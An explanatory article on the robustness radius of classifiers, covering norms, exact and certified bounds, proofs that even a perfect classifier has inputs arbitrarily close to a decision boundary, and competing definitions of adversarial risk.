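# Robustness Radius and Generalisation: Why a Perfect Classifier Still Has Inputs with Small Margins

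## What are a robustness radius, a class region and a perfect classifier?

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter is a classifier, and so is a program that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and ships. The robustness radius of an input is the largest distance it can be moved, whatever the direction, without changing its label. Interest in this quantity grew out of a security problem. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, reports that two research groups independently found that a small, carefully chosen change to an input could flip a classifier's answer. One group, working on deep image classifiers, named the altered inputs adversarial examples. An altered picture looks the same as the original to a person. The finding was hard to explain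 because the networks were highly accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Class regions and distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 brightness values. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, is a list of 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and the input domain is the set of all permitted lists. A classifier f assigns a label to every point in the domain, including the vast majority that look like television static.

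A class region is the set of all inputs to which a classifier gives the same label. Every input gets exactly one label, so the regions fill the domain without overlapping. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes a classifier as a partition of its domain. The border between the regions is the decision boundary. Most classifiers compute one score per class and return the label with the highest score, so the boundary runs through the points where the top two scores tie. If every input also has a correct label, the correct labels divide the domain into regions too, and the border between those regions is the true boundary. Training is meant to bring the decision boundary close to the true one, with varying success.

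The distance between two inputs depends on the norm, which is the rule used to measure it. The L2 norm gives the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The L-infinity norm gives the largest change in any single number. If the brightness of a two-pixel image changes from (0.50, 0.60) to (0.53, 0.64), on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 and the L-infinity distance is 0.04.

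A robustness radius means very little unless its norm is stated. The L-infinity and L2 distances nearly agree for two pixels but can differ greatly for thousands. If all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale, the L-infinity distance is about 0.03 and the L2 distance is about 1.74. The norm also affects which pixels the smallest label-changing perturbation alters. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, computed such perturbations for one image network. The perturbations were spread over all the pixels under L-infinity but concentrated in a few under norms close to L1 (the sum of the absolute changes).

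### Two versions of the radius

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) defines the robustness radius of f at x as the shortest distance between x and an input to which f gives a label different from f(x). This radius does not depend on the correct label of x. It is the distance from x to the decision boundary, also called the margin of x. Some papers also use "margin" for a different quantity, the top score minus the second-highest score, but a large score difference does not by itself imply a large distance to the boundary.

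Giraudon and colleagues instead define the radius as the largest r such that every perturbation shorter than r leaves the input with its *correct* label. This definition and that of Wang and colleagues give the same number when f classifies x correctly, but can differ when it doesn't. Suppose a photograph of a cat lies in the dog region, at distance 0.9 from the nearest input with any other label. Its radius is 0.9 by the definition of Wang and colleagues and zero by that of Giraudon and colleagues, because the photograph has the wrong label even without a perturbation.

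Stability can be checked on a deployed system, where nobody knows the correct label, but the check doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a guarantee for a confidently wrong prediction only shows that the prediction stays wrong throughout a neighbourhood. Counting errors against a classifier requires the version that uses the correct label, and therefore labelled data.

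### The linear case

For a linear classifier the radius has an exact formula. Such a classifier has a list of weights w and a number b, computes the score w·x + b (multiply each input number by its weight, add up, then add b), and returns one label if the score is positive and the other if not. The boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. The score falls fastest when x moves straight against w, and a step of L2 length t in that direction lowers it by t times ‖w‖₂, the L2 norm of w. No other step of the same length lowers it more. The radius is therefore

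|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

Under L-infinity, the most damaging step of size t changes every number by t in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by t times the sum of the absolute weights, so the divisor becomes ‖w‖₁. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derive both forms in *DeepFool*, and Franceschi and colleagues base their analysis of random noise on the same distance.

Let w = (3, 4) and b = −3.5, and take the two-pixel image (0.50, 0.60) again. Its score is 1.5 + 2.4 − 3.5 = 0.4. Its L2 radius is 0.4/5 = 0.08, and the nearest boundary point is (0.452, 0.536). Its L-infinity radius is 0.4/7, about 0.057. With the classifier unchanged, the brighter image (0.90, 0.90) is in the same class region and has a score of 2.8, so its L2 radius is 0.56, seven times as large.

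With flat boundaries and more than two classes, each rival class contributes one flat surface, so the class region is a polyhedron and the radius is the distance to its nearest face. The radius is just as easy to calculate for some curved boundaries. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) gives an example with a circular boundary of radius 2√(ln 2 + 1), about 2.60, centred at (−1, −1). An input at the centre has a robustness radius of 2.60. An input at the origin is 1.41 from the centre, so its robustness radius is 2.60 − 1.41 = 1.19.

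### Bounds for deep networks

A deep network passes its input through many layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No usable formula describes the resulting boundary. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network keeps its label at every point within a given distance of an input, so no known algorithm can do this efficiently in all cases. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the size of the smallest label-changing L1 perturbation to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. So for most networks people work with an upper and a lower bound on the robustness radius.

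The upper bound comes from an attack, a search for a nearby input with a different label. If the attack finds one at distance d, the radius is at most d. If it finds none, one may still exist. DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear around the current point, uses the linear formula to step towards the boundary, and repeats until the label flips. The procedure is greedy, so it may not find the shortest route. Even so, its average L2 perturbation was about a fifth the size of that from the fast gradient sign method, an earlier one-step attack. Using the older attack's perturbations to estimate radii would therefore have overstated them at least fivefold on average.

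A proof gives the lower bound on the robustness radius, which is called the certified radius. One kind of proof uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the top score exceeds the second-highest by m, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below m/(L√2) can change the label. The √2 allows for the two scores moving in opposite directions. With L = 1 and m = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35. For an ordinary network, estimates of L that take little compute are far too high, so the certified radii are tiny.

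Another kind of proof relaxes the problem by replacing the set of outputs that the network can produce over the ball with a larger set of simpler shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why this is sound. The larger set must include every output that an input in the ball produces, though it may include others. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, it also has the highest score everywhere in the ball. If it doesn't, the failure may occur only at the extra outputs, so the result is inconclusive.

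In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), an experiment on ten CIFAR-10 images gave certified radii (the lower bound) 1.5 to 2 times smaller than the distances at which an attack succeeded (the upper bound). The sample was small because the tightest proofs took a lot of computation. Counts of certified inputs show a similar gap. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, describe an MNIST network for which a slow prover alone certified 22 per cent of the inputs, and a fast prover followed by the slow one certified 36 per cent. The upper bound was 48 per cent. The network was the same in both runs, so the rise came only from better proofs.

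The bounds occasionally meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) determined whether each test sample for one MNIST classifier had an adversarial example within an L-infinity distance of 0.1. They found one for 4.38 per cent of the samples and proved that the rest had none.

### Accuracy, on the data and everywhere

A robustness radius describes a single input, whereas accuracy describes a classifier's performance on a probability distribution, from which both the training data and later inputs are drawn. Generalisation is accuracy on new inputs from that distribution. It can't be observed directly, so practitioners estimate it by test accuracy, the share of held-out inputs that the classifier labels correctly. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) draw the same distinction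 using the terms true loss, for the average over the whole distribution, and empirical loss, for the average over a finite sample.

Robust accuracy, which Wang and colleagues call astuteness, is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and that keep their label under every perturbation up to a fixed size r. Boundary mass is the probability that an input lies within r of the decision boundary, whether its label is right or wrong. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) call it boundary susceptibility probability in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. They express the chance that some perturbation of size r or less yields a wrong label as the ordinary error rate plus the probability that an input is labelled correctly but lies within r of a point the classifier labels differently.

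*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 CIFAR-10 models at L-infinity 8/255. The most robust one labels 93.6 per cent of unperturbed test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent. It therefore mislabels about 6 in 100 images without any perturbation, and an attacker can make it mislabel about 18 more. The robust accuracy is an upper bound because it was measured with a standard set of attacks rather than proved.

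The lowest error a classifier can achieve depends on whether the input determines the label. Suppose that 80 per cent of the patients whose scans produce exactly the same list of numbers have a disease. Then no classifier can be right about more than 80 per cent of them. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error, though it may still be wrong often. With two labels, it gives each input the more probable one. A perfect classifier gives the correct label to every input in the domain, which presupposes that every input has a correct label.

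Being correct on every input in the domain is a much stronger condition than 100 per cent accuracy, because accuracy only concerns inputs that the distribution produces. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 4, and data occur only between 0 and 1, always with label A, and between 3 and 4, always with label B. One classifier switches from A to B at 1.01, and another switches at 2. Both have 100 per cent accuracy, and they give the same labels on any test set drawn from this distribution. But the input 1 has a radius of 0.01 under the first and a radius of 1 under the second. If the true boundary is at 2, the first classifier is wrong about everything between 1.01 and 2, where there are no data. A classifier can also be wrong inside the intervals where data occur and still have perfect accuracy. If the data are spread continuously over those intervals, a classifier that mislabels only the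 number 0.5 is still 100 per cent accurate, but the input 0.501 then has a radius of at most 0.001.

The Bayes classifier has the same gap. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, treat it as undefined where data never occur, and Chowdhury and Urner note that many different classifiers qualify as Bayes classifiers. Both papers give each point in the empty space the label of the nearest data region, which puts the switch between labels at 2 in the example. This convention is sensible, but it does not show that those points have correct labels, since a picture of static, for example, may be neither a cat nor a dog.

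A classifier that is correct only on the data can have small radii because its boundary can run anywhere there are no data. Small radii are harder to explain for a perfect classifier, which labels every input correctly, including any input an attacker has altered. Giraudon and colleagues write that such a classifier "would by definition be robust", and in the same paragraph they observe that it still divides the domain into class regions, so some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary. Those inputs therefore have tiny radii.

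## Why must some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary?

Giraudon and colleagues conclude from the division into class regions that robustness cannot be uniform over a region, even for a perfect classifier. They don't prove that some inputs must lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, and that claim needs two conditions they don't state. The classifier must use at least two labels, and the domain must be connected, roughly meaning that it is all in one piece. Images with real-valued brightness between 0 and 1 form a connected domain because any blend of two such images is also a permitted image, so the straight segment between them stays in the domain.

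### Proof by halving

Suppose two inputs a and b have different labels and are a distance D apart, and the segment between them lies in the domain. The midpoint's label must differ from a's or b's, so at least one half of the segment has endpoints with different labels. That half can be bisected in the same way, and after k rounds there are two differently labelled inputs at a distance of D/2^k. Each has a radius of at most D/2^k, because the other is that close and has a different label. Since D/2^k falls below any positive number for large enough k, no positive minimum radius holds for every input.

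*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) fits a linear classifier to five numbers: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. The fitted classifier switches labels at about 0.6946. If the halving starts from 0.4 and 0.7, the first five midpoints (0.55, 0.625, 0.6625, 0.68125 and 0.690625) all have label 0, so the lower end moves up each time. The sixth, about 0.6953, has label 1. The remaining pair is about 0.0047 apart, which is the original gap of 0.3 divided by 2⁶.

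If the halving continues forever, the segments shrink to a single point, here the switching point. Every ball around that point contains inputs with at least two different labels, so the point's radius is zero. Izza and Marques-Silva prove their version by finding such a point on the segment directly. They conclude that no classifier with two or more labels on real-valued inputs is robust everywhere at any fixed distance, under any of the usual norms.

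In some connected domains, the straight segment between two inputs leaves the domain, so the argument needs a chain of inputs instead. For any positive r, a connected domain contains a chain from a to b in which each input is less than r from the next. If every radius were at least r, no step along the chain could change the label, so a and b would have the same label.

The proof does not depend on whether the labels are correct, so it also applies to the perfect classifier. Let a be a photograph of a cat and b a photograph of a dog, both in the CIFAR-10 format of 3,072 numbers. The midpoints are blends of the two, and the perfect classifier labels every one correctly. Two such images are at most √3072, or about 55.4, apart in L2 distance. After 20 halvings, the remaining two are at most about 0.00005 apart. Nobody could see the difference between them, but their correct labels differ, and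 the classifier labels both correctly. Their radii are tiny because the true boundary passes between them.

If there is no fact about which blend is the last cat, the blends around the transition have no correct label, and no perfect classifier exists over the whole domain. A third label, "neither", would give them one, but the cat region would then border the "neither" region, and repeatedly halving the segment between a cat image and a "neither" image would again produce inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) does add a label for inputs near the boundary, on which the model declines to answer. The paper can then require robustness everywhere only because it does not count a switch between an ordinary label and the extra one as a violation.

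### The band beside a boundary

An input with a radius of zero always has other inputs with small radii around it, because the radii of two inputs in the same class region differ by at most the distance between them. Let x and y be two such inputs, and let z be the nearest input to y with a different label. The distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. Since z also has a different label from x, the radius of x is at most the radius of y plus the distance between x and y. The same holds with x and y exchanged.

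The radius changes by at most one unit per unit moved. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for the L2 norm, and *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* (Liu and Hansen, 2025) proves a similar statement for L1, L2, L-infinity and the norms between L2 and L-infinity. If the other region does not include its own edge and so has no input nearest to y, the proof can instead use inputs whose distance from y is arbitrarily close to the radius at y.

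An input with a radius of 0.5 that moves by 0.1 keeps a radius of at least 0.4. An input 0.01 away from a zero-radius point has a radius of at most 0.01, whichever side of the boundary it is on. The label changes abruptly at the boundary, but the radius has to fall gradually to zero as an input approaches it. Training can move a boundary, straighten it or remove parts of it, but it cannot produce a class region in which every input, right up to the boundary, has a radius of at least 0.1.

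Inputs with different labels limit each other's radii too. On the segment from x to y, points within x's radius of x have x's label, and points within y's radius of y have y's label. No point has both labels, so the two stretches cannot overlap, and the two radii add up to at most the distance between x and y. For example, a cat image and a dog image at a distance of 2 cannot both have radii above 1, even under a perfect classifier.

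This last result requires the segment to lie in the domain. Von Berg and colleagues state it for every domain in which a path, even a curved one, joins any two inputs, but their proof uses the straight segment. A U-shaped domain shows why this matters. Suppose its left arm has one label and its right arm another, with the boundary in the curve at the bottom. Two inputs that face each other across a gap of width g are each other's nearest differently labelled input. Each has a radius of g, so their radii add up to 2g.

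### A square cut in half

In a simple example, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The correct label is A when x₁ is below 0.5 and B otherwise, and the classifier follows this rule exactly. The shortest way to change the label is to move x₁ to 0.5 and leave x₂ alone, so the radius is |x₁ − 0.5|. The radius is the same under L1, L2 and L-infinity because only x₁ has to change.

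If the inputs are distributed uniformly over the square, the radius is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. The inputs with a radius below r fill a strip of width 2r around the cut, so their share is 2r. Ten per cent of inputs have a radius below 0.05, and 1 per cent have a radius below 0.005. The classifier labels every unperturbed input correctly, but its robust accuracy for perturbations up to 0.05 is 90 per cent.

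The square is also an exception to Giraudon and colleagues' remark that inputs at the "center" of a class region are likely to have large radii. The centre of the left region is (0.25, 0.5), and its radius is 0.25, which is the average. The most robust inputs, with a radius of 0.5, are at the outer edge of the domain, where x₁ = 0 or x₁ = 1. An input is robust when it is far from other labels, and there are no other labels beyond the edge of the domain. The remark is right when a boundary encloses a region on all sides, like the circular boundary in the previous section.

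The claim also holds if everything outside the domain counts as a further class. Liu and Hansen define the distance to the boundary this way, which makes the edge of the domain a boundary. The largest L2 radius in the square would then be 0.25, along the middle of each half. The mean radius would drop from 0.25 to about 0.10, and the share of inputs with a radius below 0.05 would rise from 10 to 28 per cent. But when Liu and Hansen calculate the distance for a step function between −1 and 1, they measure only the distance to the step, not to the ends. For images, it is sensible to ignore the edge of the domain, because a pixel cannot be darker than black and an attacker therefore cannot move an input past that edge. Wang and colleagues likewise count only differently labelled inputs inside the domain.

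### Exceptions

A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so it has no boundary and its radius is infinite everywhere. It is also nearly useless, since with ten equally common classes it is right 10 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues remark that only the constant classifier has a lower bound on its radius everywhere. That is true if the domain is connected, but other classifiers can have such a bound if the domain is in separate pieces.

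Liu and Hansen give a one-dimensional example. The domain consists of the numbers from −1 to −ε and from ε to 1, for some small positive ε, and the classifier gives negative and positive numbers different labels. The closest inputs with different labels are −ε and ε, so every input has a radius of at least 2ε if only inputs in the domain count. The halving proof fails because the midpoint, 0, is not in the domain.

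The gap must have some width for this to work. If the domain is every number from −1 to 1 except 0, it is in two pieces, but inputs on opposite sides of 0 can be arbitrarily close together. For example, −0.001 and 0.001 are only 0.002 apart. The boundary must also run only through gaps, because if the classifier divides one of the pieces between two labels, the proof applies inside that piece.

Gaps in the data are much more common than gaps in the domain. A photo collection may contain nothing between cats and dogs, but an image classifier still accepts every blend of the two, and an attacker may submit one. Even the gap in the data may be narrower than it looks, since Liu and Hansen expect the smallest distance between classes to shrink as more examples are collected. A gap in the domain requires a rule that excludes some inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva suggest such rules for combinations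 that make no sense, such as an elderly person with a young person's age. They do not work out the consequences for robustness, and write that, as far as they know, nobody else had.

For discrete inputs, the smallest radius is one step rather than zero. An 8-bit pixel value has 256 levels, which are 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Two different 8-bit images are therefore at least 1/255 apart under L-infinity, and no input has a smaller radius than that. An image with one label can be turned into an image with another in at most 255 moves, each of which shifts every value that still differs one level closer to its target. Each move has L-infinity length 1/255, and the label must change at one of them, so the images just before and just after that move both have a radius of 1/255. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255, the size in the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, is eight times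 as large. Unless a classifier gives every 8-bit image the same label, it therefore cannot resist such perturbations at every input.

For inputs made of categories, such as a person's blood group, a natural distance is the number of entries that differ, so the smallest possible change is one entry. Izza and Marques-Silva used this distance to test binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values. In every experiment, they found two inputs that differed in one entry and received different labels.

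### Pseudo-certified robustness

No classifier with a boundary can have a fixed minimum radius everywhere, but Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, found a weaker condition that a classifier with two labels can satisfy. They fix a perturbation size ε and call a classifier certifiably robust at x if the whole ball of radius ε centred on x lies in x's class region. This stronger condition fails within ε of the boundary, so it fails somewhere for every non-trivial classifier.

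Their weaker condition, pseudo-certified robustness, requires that *some* ball of radius ε contains x and lies wholly inside x's class region, but x need not be at the ball's centre. Suppose a plane at x₁ = 0.5 separates two classes and ε is 0.1. An input with x₁ = 0.45 is not certifiably robust, because the ball centred on it reaches 0.55. But a ball centred at x₁ = 0.38 extends from 0.28 to 0.48, so it contains the input and stays on the left of the plane. Another such ball exists for an input with x₁ = 0.4999, whose robustness radius is 0.0001. Pseudo-certified robustness therefore allows arbitrarily small robustness radii. It restricts the shape of each class region, which must be a union of balls of radius ε. A strip 0.15 wide fails because no ball of radius 0.1 fits inside it, and the tip of a sharp corner also fails under L2.

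The condition is useful because an optimal classifier can satisfy it. An optimal classifier has the lowest possible adversarial risk, which is the probability that some perturbation of size ε or less produces a wrong label. If the region of label +1 has a thin spike, we can shrink the region to the inputs whose ε-balls lie entirely inside it, then take all the ε-balls around those inputs. The result is a union of balls without the spike.

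Removing the spike from the +1 region cannot raise the adversarial risk. Every input whose whole ε-ball lay inside the old region still has that ball inside the new one, so no robustly correct +1 input is lost. Inputs in the spike were within ε of the other label, so an attacker could already change the classifier's answer on them. The change also protects some inputs of class −1, which an attacker can no longer push into the spike.

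Starting from this construction, Awasthi and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier exists with a pseudo-certifiably robust +1 region, provided that the inputs of at least one class have a continuous distribution. They also prove that an optimal classifier, which may be a different one, exists whose −1 region has this property. The theorem covers one class's region at a time, although they say in their introduction that the property holds at every point. This is the corrected result, as an error in the original definition had undermined the 2021 theorem.

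### From existence to frequency

The halving proof finds at least one input with a radius of zero, and the band argument adds its neighbours. Neither gives the probability of meeting such an input. Two functions from Liu and Hansen show that this probability can vary widely, even though the partition argument applies equally to both. Both functions take numbers between −1 and 1. The first gives negative numbers one label and the rest another, so its radius at x is |x|, which averages 0.5 over the interval. The second does the same for rational numbers but reverses the labels for irrational ones. Rational and irrational numbers lie arbitrarily close to each other everywhere, so its radius is zero at every input.

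A robustness certificate for a single input can be correct even though other inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, so the existence of those inputs doesn't justify Izza and Marques-Silva's conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". In their own example, the training point 0.7 lies 0.0054 from the switching point, so a certified radius of 0.005 for 0.7 is correct. No certificate with a positive radius is possible at the switching point itself, but the certificate for 0.7 doesn't cover that input. The proof rules out the claim that a classifier is robust at every input of a connected domain, and a sample of certified test images cannot support that claim.

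Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, accept that every classification problem of this kind has unstable points, but hold that these need not matter if they occupy a small enough part of the input space. For a deployed classifier, the size of that part should be measured by the probability that an input falls in it, rather than by its volume. In the square cut at x₁ = 0.5, every input in the data has a radius of at least 0.1 if all the data have x₁ below 0.4 or above 0.6, but at most 0.05 if all the data have x₁ between 0.45 and 0.55. The classifier and the radius at each point of the square are the same in both cases.

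## In what sense is a classifier that is always right also robust?

Giraudon and colleagues write that a perfect classifier can have inputs with tiny radii and still be robust by definition, because "robust" has two senses. It can mean that the label stays the same when an input moves a short way, or that the label is still correct after the move, which is always true of a perfect classifier. The correct label changes at a true boundary, so no classifier can be robust in both senses for an input close to that boundary.

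### Two risks

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, express each sense as a risk, meaning a probability of failure. Let h be the classifier, c the correct labelling and ρ the largest permitted perturbation. The distribution produces an input x, and an attacker may replace it with any z in B_ρ(x), the ball of inputs within distance ρ of x. The constant-in-the-ball risk is

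P(some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x)),

and the exact-in-the-ball risk is

P(some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z)).

A perfect classifier is robust in the exact-in-the-ball sense, which compares its answer on an altered input with the correct label of that altered input. Since h(z) equals c(z) everywhere, its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero for every distribution and every ρ. The constant-in-the-ball version instead uses the correct label of the original input, so a perfect classifier's risk is the probability that some input within ρ of x has a different correct label. Robust accuracy is one minus the constant-in-the-ball risk.

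Some papers instead compare h(z) with h(x), the classifier's answer before the change, which gives the version of the robustness radius that ignores correct labels. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) show in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that all three comparisons agree if the classifier is right about the original inputs and no permitted perturbation changes the correct label. They call the second condition "truth proximity". It is plausible for photographs and invisible perturbations, but it does not hold in general. When it fails, they prefer the exact version because every successful attack under it produces a real misclassification.

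The exact version uses the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect classifier gets no input wrong, so this distance is infinite even where the robustness radius is 0.001.

### A threshold on a line

Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the correct label is A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards, and an attacker can move an input by up to 0.1. The attacker can move the input 0.45 to 0.52, where the perfect classifier correctly outputs B. Constant-in-the-ball risk counts this as a failure because the correct label at 0.45 is A. The same happens to every input between 0.4 and 0.6, so the constant-in-the-ball risk is 0.2. The exact-in-the-ball risk is 0 because the classifier is correct wherever the attacker moves the input.

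Two worse classifiers make useful comparisons:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.5 (perfect) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Switches at 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Always answers A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Under the constant version, the perfect classifier is no better than one that mislabels a tenth of all inputs. Any switching point from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a risk of 0.2, because moving it within that range removes as many failures from one class as it adds to the other.

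With larger perturbations, the perfect classifier has a higher risk than a useless constant classifier that always answers A. If the attacker can move inputs by 0.3, the perfect classifier fails on every input between 0.2 and 0.8, so its risk is 0.6. The constant classifier fails only on the B inputs, so its risk is 0.5.

### Parity

Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the inputs are strings of bits and the distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. A parity function returns whether the number of ones in certain chosen positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the correct label, so every input is one flip away from the other class. If the classifier is the parity function itself and ρ = 1, its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1, the worst possible value, while its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.

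Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, points out that a classifier that always answers "even" has a constant-in-the-ball risk of only 1/2 if all strings are equally likely. Gourdeau also proves a similar result for rules that answer "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. With three such bits, an eighth of the strings have all three set to 1, and another three eighths are one bit flip away. The correct rule fails on both groups, so its risk is 1/2, while a classifier that always answers "no" fails only on the first group, so its risk is 1/8.

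The constant version assumes that permitted perturbations don't change the correct label. This assumption is false at every input for parity and at a fifth of inputs for the threshold. These examples don't show that the constant version is useless, because a parity function should change its output when a single bit flips.

### Counting only perturbations that keep the correct label

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the assumption part of the definition. It calls a perturbation adversarial only if the altered input is still in the domain, its correct label is unchanged, and the classifier gets it wrong. The correct labelling therefore has no adversarial perturbation at any input.

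Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had used a form of this condition that also works when labels are uncertain. An altered image that is still realistic counts as an adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one. They used this condition to criticise Tsipras and colleagues' theoretical argument that accuracy and robustness conflict, because the adversarial examples in that argument may change their true label.

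*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) counts a changed prediction as an adversarial error only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the original and perturbed inputs the same label. The classifier under test must also agree with the reference on the original input, so that an ordinary mistake isn't counted again as an adversarial one. The paper proves that if the reference is a Bayes classifier, any classifier that minimises ordinary error plus a fixed multiple of this adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier. Without the condition that the reference label stays the same, the proof must also assume that an input has zero probability of lying within the perturbation size of the Bayes classifier's boundary.

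The label-preserving version is more lenient than the exact one. In the threshold example, the classifier that switches at 0.6 is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6, where the correct label is B. An attacker can move any B input between 0.5 and 0.7 into this range without changing its correct label, so the label-preserving risk is 0.2, counting inputs that are wrong from the start. The exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.3 because it also includes the A inputs between 0.4 and 0.5. Moving one of those past 0.5 changes its correct label to B while the classifier still outputs A, an error the label-preserving version does not count.

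*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) compares the three versions for general sets of perturbations. A classifier that is robust at an input in either the exact or the constant sense is also robust there in the label-preserving sense, but label-preserving robustness implies neither of the other two.

### The labels each version needs

Checking the constant version at a training example requires that example's label and the classifier's outputs on nearby inputs. The exact and label-preserving versions also require the correct labels of the altered inputs, which nobody has labelled. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives this lack of labels as the practical reason why most studies use the constant version. Gourdeau and colleagues add that the constant version still makes sense when the same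 input can have different labels, whereas the exact version assumes that each input has one correct label.

Getting the missing labels is hard. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) study learners that can ask questions about the neighbourhood of their training examples. One kind of question asks for the correct label of a single nearby point, while a more powerful kind asks whether the classifier is right everywhere in a ball around an example and, if not, for a point where it is wrong. They prove that if this ball is smaller than the attacker's, then for many kinds of labelling no amount of data makes robust learning possible for every distribution, but they give algorithms that succeed when the two balls are the same size. In practice, a person or a simulated attacker would have to answer these questions. The paper cites a 1992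 experiment by Baum and Lang on handwritten characters, in which the points an algorithm chose for labelling often looked meaningless to the people labelling them.

Chowdhury and Urner propose a compromise, an adaptive loss that requires a classifier's label to stay constant around x only as far as a chosen Bayes classifier's label does. In the threshold example, the input 0.45 would need a constant label within 0.05 rather than 0.1, and the perfect classifier would meet the requirement at every input. But the Bayes classifier is unknown, so this loss can't simply be computed from a sample either.

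Gourdeau concludes that the constant version suits tasks whose classes are far apart, and the exact version suits tasks in which many inputs lie near the true boundary. The thesis gives CIFAR-10 as an example of well-separated classes, since a boat looks nothing like a dog, and MNIST as a doubtful case, since a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. This advice is sensible, but following it requires knowing roughly where the true boundary lies.

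### Perfect accuracy without robustness

A classifier that is right only about the inputs that occur in the data can still have a high exact-in-the-ball risk. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with two dictators, which are functions that return one fixed bit of the input and ignore the others. The dictator c₁ returns the first bit, and c₂ returns the second. In the data, the first two bits are always equal and the others are random.

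On every input that occurs, c₁ and c₂ give the same label, so both have 100 per cent accuracy whichever is the correct labelling, and a learner cannot tell which it is from any number of examples. But flipping the first bit of any input in the data makes them disagree. If c₂ is correct and the learner has chosen c₁, every input in the data is one flip away from an error, so the classifier has an ordinary error of 0 and an exact-in-the-ball risk of 1. It also fails the label-preserving version, because flipping the first bit leaves the correct label, the second bit, unchanged.

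Choosing a different classifier doesn't solve the problem. c₁ and c₂ give different answers at the flipped input, so any classifier h must disagree with at least one of them there. Its risks measured against c₁ and c₂ therefore add up to at least 1, so the risk is at least 1/2 for at least one of the two possible truths. Choosing between c₁ and c₂ by coin toss gives an average risk of exactly 1/2, so no learner can do better on average than guessing.

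An attacker can submit inputs whose first and second bits differ, even if such inputs never occur naturally. It may be unfair to expect the right answer on them. Gourdeau's thesis makes a similar point about duplicated features, since an input in which the two copies differ may not represent anything meaningful. But the problem also arises when every input is possible. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if an attacker can flip one bit, no class of labellings is robustly learnable from a reasonable number of examples under every distribution, except for trivial classes. These contain at most two functions, which differ on every input. In the proof, the inputs that would distinguish two candidate labellings do occur, but so rarely that a sample may well contain none of them.

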